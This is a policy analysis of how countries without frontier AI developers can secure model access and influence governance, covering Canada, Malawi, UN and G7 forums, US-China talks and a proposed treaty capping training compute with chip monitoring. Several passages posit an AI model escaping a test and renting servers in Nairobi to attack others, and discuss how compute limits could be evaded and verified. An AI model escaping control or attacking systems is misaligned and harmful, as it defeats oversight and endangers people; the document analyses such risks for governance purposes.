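Gulf money is already going to Europe. In June, Mistral, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and Abu Dhabi's MGX announced plans to expand a French data-centre project to as much as 3 gigawatts, with priority access for Mistral. In September, the Emirates announced a €40 billion investment package for Germany, including about 1 gigawatt of data centres. For Europeans, this is better than renting capacity in the Gulf, because a server in France is under French law and much farther from Iran's drones.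 Renting in Abu Dhabi makes more sense for training a model than for running a hospital service that has to work every minute, because engineers can save a copy of the model elsewhere and resume training after an interruption. Data centres in either region are likely to use Nvidia chips, so the United States would keep its control over supply.

### Does a country need the best model?

States without frontier models probably do not need to build their own for most work. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a press notice about Britain and Canada, argues that models close to the frontier are good enough for most uses in manufacturing, health care and shipping, provided organisations build them into everyday work.

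Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants to catch fraud. Existing models can compare declarations and spot anomalies. The authority is held back because officials have to justify every decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model doesn't change that. The United States began a $27 billion programme to digitise hospital records in 2009, and more than a decade later doctors spent about half their day on the records and a quarter with patients.

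Cyber defence is the clearest exception, because a defender needs to find flaws before an attacker does. Leicht adds businesses such as high-speed trading, where a small advantage wins the whole deal. He thinks competition in other industries will become more like that as AI spreads, which would add to the exceptions. For now, a government can save a lot of money by reserving guaranteed access to the newest model for teams that may need it, such as cybersecurity, and using other models for routine work like answering questions about parking permits.

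### A rich middle power: Canada

Canada can use parts of all four strategies. It has energy, researchers, public money and its own developer, and its trade war with the United States makes full alignment unattractive. Its June 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, combines Canadian-controlled computing capacity with laws against specific harms and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

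Germany is Canada's main partner. In February the two governments signed a declaration of intent on computing capacity, research and training, and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). By April, Finland had agreed to explore joining the alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026).

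A declaration of intent does not require anyone to spend money, but some funding has followed. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero is a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to develop AI that is safe by design. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that it will use the money for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. Leicht considers LawZero's search for a new approach worthwhile but unlikely to succeed.

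On the same day, Cohere signed an agreement to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval, according to *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026). In October the Canadian government announced that it would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company promised to stay Canadian. When Canada's AI minister visited Berlin in November, he also met Switzerland's federal chancellor and ministers from France and the Netherlands, according to *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026).

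Canada has also committed C$2 billion to computing capacity. The Cohere stake and the LawZero money, some of which is German, bring the total to up to C$3.9 billion, less than 1% of the cost of Leicht's project. Meta plans to spend C$13 billion on one data centre in Alberta. Canada is therefore paying for a fallback that it controls, not for a place at the frontier. C$3.9 billion is a plausible price for that fallback if hospitals and government departments actually test their software on it.

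Meta's plans also show that Canada could trade fast power connections for access to AI models. American companies want power soon, and few places can connect a data centre within a year. In return, Canada could ask these companies to promise to sell Canadians every model they sell in the United States, with compensation for interruptions. Provinces run most of the electricity system, so Ottawa would first need Alberta's agreement, and Alberta may care more about jobs than about access to models.

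### A small low-income state: Malawi

Malawi has far fewer choices. Leicht's project would cost more than 30 times its annual GDP, and a large data centre would use a big share of its grid's electricity. Malawi has deposits of uranium, rare earths and graphite, but foreign companies hold the main projects and buyers can get these minerals elsewhere. Stanford FSI could not say what leverage countries without bargaining chips would have. It notes that philanthropic organisations now broker deals between American developers and poorer countries for particular uses, but doubts whether such deals can grow into anything larger.

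Buying AI capacity, preferably with neighbours, is the realistic option. If Malawi, Zambia and Mozambique wanted an AI assistant for their clinics, they could together ask several developers to bid for one contract with a fixed price, records in a format other systems can read, and notice before any change to the model. The Pan American Health Organization has bought vaccines for groups of countries in a similar way since the 1970s. The three countries could also share the cost of testing in Chichewa, which is spoken in all of them. AI Singapore has gone further by developing its SEA-LION models for the languages of South-East Asia.

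The fallback is affordable. If one clinic visit takes 2,000 tokens, the eight-chip server described above could handle 1,800 visits an hour, or 14,400 in an eight-hour day. It could have handled every visit in Penda Health's Nairobi study in less than three such days. Two servers, in case one fails, might cost around $1 million with backup power. The US government does not currently enforce a licence requirement for such chips in most countries, but it could start, so states have a reason to buy them before they need them.

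Staff would be harder to find than servers. Engineers have to install updates, check the open model's advice in Chichewa and practise switching over from the hosted model. A donor who pays for equipment may not pay their salaries for ten years. If Malawi can't keep two or three such engineers, it should rent the fallback from a university or company in the region, and make sure its clinics can still treat patients when both systems are down.

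## Can international bodies give these states a say?

International bodies give states without frontier models a chance to speak and provide some shared evidence. But no global body has yet forced a developer to test, delay or limit a frontier model, and forums with the most members have the least influence over developers. The United States and China, home to all the frontier developers, have begun to settle a few matters between themselves.

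A forum is most useful to Kenya or Malawi if they can join it, the developers' home states take part, members get information that isn't public, and its decisions are binding. None of the main forums meets all four conditions.

| Forum | Who is in it | United States and China | What members receive | Does anything bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Both are members | A hearing and a scientific report | No |
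| G7 | Seven rich democracies and the EU, plus guests | United States only | Talks with leaders and company executives | No |
| AI summit series | States the host invites | Both | Joint statements and contacts | No |
| Network of government testing institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | United States only | Testing methods and results of joint exercises | No |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Both | Incident warnings and testing practices, once it works | No published treaty |

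### The United Nations in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), it was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members together with companies, researchers and campaigners. A six-month consultation before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference matters for later negotiations because a ministry without engineers may care more about getting engineers than about a testing standard for models in California.

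The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. The Dialogue has no power to make rules, and its current mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reports to the Dialogue, has a three-year mandate and 40 members who serve as individuals. The General Assembly approved the members in February by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In its first report, the panel estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also warns that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act.

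The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. A small government therefore gets a free scientific briefing that it could not have produced, but must decide for itself what to do. The panel also cannot compel developers to share unpublished test results. At a policy forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants complained that outsiders know little about how developers manage risks beyond what the companies choose to publish.

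The UN Security Council is the only UN body that could impose duties on every member. On 23 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed it on dangers such as AI systems that improve themselves and escape human control (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026; ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). But the United States and China can each veto a Council decision, and most adopter states serve on the Council only for occasional two-year terms.

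### The G7 and the AI summits

The G7 summit at Évian, France, opened on 15 June, three days after the US order against Anthropic's models. President Macron's government invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral to a working lunch with the leaders. It also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the summit's discussions. The discussions on AI centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

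Kenya therefore had unusually direct contact with people who could affect its hospitals' software. But it attended as a guest, and the next host, the United States, can choose different guests. The leaders' nine declarations dealt more with protecting children online than with frontier models. None mentioned the G7's Hiroshima process, under which companies voluntarily report how they manage AI risks, although officials had updated it in May.

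The separate series of AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. That meeting led to the *International AI Safety Report*. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Later summits were larger and focused more on investment and adoption. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary text in New Delhi in February 2026.

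The promises companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks were probably the most useful to states without frontier models, since anyone can read a published framework and California later made such documents compulsory. A summit can therefore influence binding rules, but only if a government with power over the companies passes them.

The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, and the United States and Canada have signed it. The treaty is a weak tool against frontier risks because it exempts national security and lets each party decide how to apply its principles to private companies.

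### The institutes that test models

In November 2024, government AI safety institutes and similar offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU formed an international network. Its members work on testing methods and run joint exercises. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement" and "evaluation".

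Countries without a frontier developer can contribute language expertise to safety testing. In one exercise, teams from the network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Malay, and found that safeguards tended to work slightly less well outside English. American laboratories often lack people who can judge whether a harmful answer in Swahili is accurate enough to be dangerous, and Kenya could supply them.

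Membership does not entitle an institute to test an unreleased model. The American centre has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the British and Canadian institutes also depend on developers' consent. Germany's new institute is in a slightly better position, because the EU can demand access to models under the AI Act and could use German testers. A Kenyan institute has no such law to rely on and would need Britain or the United States to share confidential results they received from companies.

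### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and each meeting produced slightly more on AI than the one before. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Trump's comments suggested that the two discussed little about AI in Beijing in May beyond shared safety standards. China announced a dialogue on AI, but a week later the United States had not.

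The White House announced two results of the September summit in Washington: a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that both governments had confirmed the channel, but that there were no major breakthroughs.

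Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

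In the clearest result from Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This could protect people far outside both countries, but it rests on Bessent's description, and there is no known way to check it. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

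Reports of the three meetings do not mention any consultation with other states about AI. Russia's president was due to join Trump and Xi for separate talks in Shenzhen, but *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) lists nuclear arms and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East among the expected topics.

In the game with two hosts and an outsider, an agreement between the hosts protected the outsider because it removed the source of the harm. With an alert channel, the hosts only warn each other about the harm. If a model escaped from a test in California and attacked servers in Nairobi, under this arrangement the United States could warn China but would have no duty to warn Kenya.

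American decisions about China can also directly affect third countries. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. This may close much of the gap that the July rule left for the Gulf hosts, which could lose customers as a result.

### Why the United States rejects global governance

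The Trump administration accepts talks about AI but not an international authority over it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". In Shenzhen, Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation" that stifled it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

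The administration gives two main reasons. It thinks regulation would slow a technology that brings growth and investment, and it fears losing its lead to China. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. It is also reasonable to worry that some inspectors from a body that includes China might tell Chinese competitors how American laboratories train their models. A body that worked by consensus could take years to respond to a new danger.

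These reasons count against a world regulator with power over American releases, but they don't explain why the United States would refuse to send Kenya an incident warning, or to share with allies the testing practices it expects to share with China. The administration itself used strong controls when it took Fable 5 off the market worldwide. In practice, it objects mainly to other governments having power over American companies.

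Xi presents himself as the more cooperative leader. He said in Washington that AI should always remain "under human control", and he promised $20 million for APEC cooperation in Shenzhen. APEC works through voluntary commitments and consensus, so his position binds China to little unless it accepts checks on its own developers.

### Agreements to stop or limit frontier development

Some researchers want the two powers to agree on much more than warnings. The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that believes AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting progress towards such systems, potentially for decades, while keeping today's AI in use.

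They argue that restraint by one country gains little time. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, a third country might reach the current frontier within a couple of years. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and he too warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

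At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit states with significant power or particular influence over AI development. Security benefits and access to computing capacity for permitted uses would encourage other countries to join the wider coalition, and those that refused could face economic sanctions.

| Activity | Rule under the proposal |
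|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | Free |
| More than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one place | Only in a monitored facility |
| Research that advances towards superintelligence or helps evade checks | Banned, as narrowly as possible |

These limits are strict by present standards. Training Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the ban's threshold. The limits would also affect ordinary projects in adopter states. A university in Nairobi that trained a Swahili model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens would need the coalition's permission. Using the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, that training would take about 5 × 10^22 operations.

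The limit on chips makes the training limits harder to evade. If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower threshold but about two years to reach the upper one. A secret project would therefore need either a long time or a site large enough to find. Malawi's two eight-chip servers for clinics would just fit under the limit, but a third in the same building would trigger monitoring.

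To check compliance, the coalition would trace new chips through the few companies that make them, and look for existing chips using company reports, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to large sites. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether a customer was training a new model or only running an existing one.

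Adopter states could help with much of this. Their customs officers see chip shipments, their electricity companies see unusual demand, and no inspector can lawfully enter a building without the host's consent. A state could withhold that cooperation and offer itself as a refuge for developers. The Emirates would have a lot to bargain with because they host so many chips, and so would the Netherlands and South Korea because of what they supply. Malawi could offer little beyond a promise not to host a secret site, but the coalition would have reason to listen if enough small states asked for something in return for that promise.

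The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for what adopters might ask for. States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them, and the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Adopters could similarly ask for guaranteed access to safe models and a seat among those who decide which models are safe. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly. That is a sensible reason if thresholds need frequent revision, but a small council would leave most countries subject to sanctions under rules that two governments wrote.

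The proposal has other serious weaknesses, several of which its designers acknowledge. A halt would give up useful advances, risk leaking commercial secrets through inspections, and create some new routes to authoritarian power. Better algorithms would weaken the thresholds, so the plan also has to restrict research. Neither government now wants such an agreement. The design is still useful for adopters, because even much milder limits would require tracking chips and inspecting large sites.

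### A small group or every country?

Unlike a body of 193 governments, a small group of countries can keep test results confidential, hire people with security clearances and agree on a method within months. Countries that already have competent institutes also have something to offer developers. If Britain, Canada, Japan and Germany tested models together, a company could go through one thorough evaluation instead of four, which would give it a reason to cooperate even if no law required it.

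But a group like that will tend to test for what worries its own members. It may never test safeguards in Chichewa. It would also have little authority to ask Malawi to report chips or follow an inspection rule that Malawi had no part in writing. Any state left outside can become a haven, so limits on development will eventually require nearly universal membership.

In universal talks, the most reluctant powerful member often decides how much gets done. Some participants at the forum that Tanner and colleagues describe saw the Geneva talks as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to influence AI governance. Others found the talks abstract, and most doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. One speaker thought the UN would be most useful coordinating existing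 institutions.

For now, the more promising arrangement is a small testing group that admits a few adopters as full members and publishes as much as it safely can for the rest. Kenya already belongs to the institutes' network, which is a start. States in the group could choose some of the tests, though they could not veto releases. Developers would then learn about faults in languages such as Swahili before hospitals encountered them.

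### Who can send a delegation?

A UN advisory body found in 2024 that seven countries took part in all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. The Global Dialogue has since ended that formal exclusion.

A state can have a seat in an international body and still lack the staff to use it. In the summer of 2026, AI meetings were held in Évian, Washington, Geneva and Shanghai within about six weeks. On 7 July, the Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society were all under way in Geneva, so a ministry with one AI specialist had to choose between them.

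There is little direct evidence on how well low-income countries negotiate about AI once they join international bodies. The network of institutes had no low-income founding member, as the World Bank classes Kenya, which was a founding member, as lower-middle-income. Few African countries joined China's new AI cooperation organisation. The UN panel concluded that the AI divide comes from unequal access to the technology and from unequal capacity to influence it, including a lack of skilled public servants.

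Rwanda and Togo have another route to the companies through the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of roughly 44 members that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July. Senior figures from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic also sit on it. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The commission may bring the two countries internet connections and useful contacts, but it gives neither of them access to safety tests.

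### Shared staff, shared tests and faster warnings

Poor countries already share experts in other technical fields. Pacific island states use a common aviation safety office in Vanuatu because few could employ a full set of inspectors. If eight African states each paid for two AI specialists, they would have a team of 16. Two could follow the negotiations, several could test models in local languages, and the rest could help ministries with contracts and repairs. The states would have to agree on whose problems came first and on salaries high enough to keep the staff from leaving for technology companies.

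Such a team would make membership of a testing network worthwhile. It could run a Chichewa test on each new version of a hosted model through the ordinary API, without seeing the weights or asking the US government for anything. If the model recommended dangerous doses, the team could warn clinics in all eight states and tell the developer. Participants at Tanner and colleagues' forum broadly favoured continuous evaluation, since models change after release, and wanted independent evaluators in addition to the government institutes.

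Warnings about incidents need less expertise and might be easier for the United States to accept. They could follow the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in 1986, months after Chernobyl. It requires a country that has an accident to notify the countries it may affect. An AI version would have to define an incident, set a deadline in hours and name an office in each country that can be reached at any time. California and New York have already coordinated their definitions of an incident, and the OECD has a taxonomy that more governments could adopt.

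The country sending the warning would also benefit. If an escaped model rented servers in Nairobi to continue an attack on an American company, Kenyan authorities would be the ones with the legal power to shut them off, but they could do so only if somebody told them which servers to look for.

A warning sent to 193 governments could well leak to attackers before anyone had repaired anything. A sensible system would send technical details only to response teams that could use them and keep them secret, and would give everyone else a simple instruction, such as to take a certain kind of server offline by midnight.
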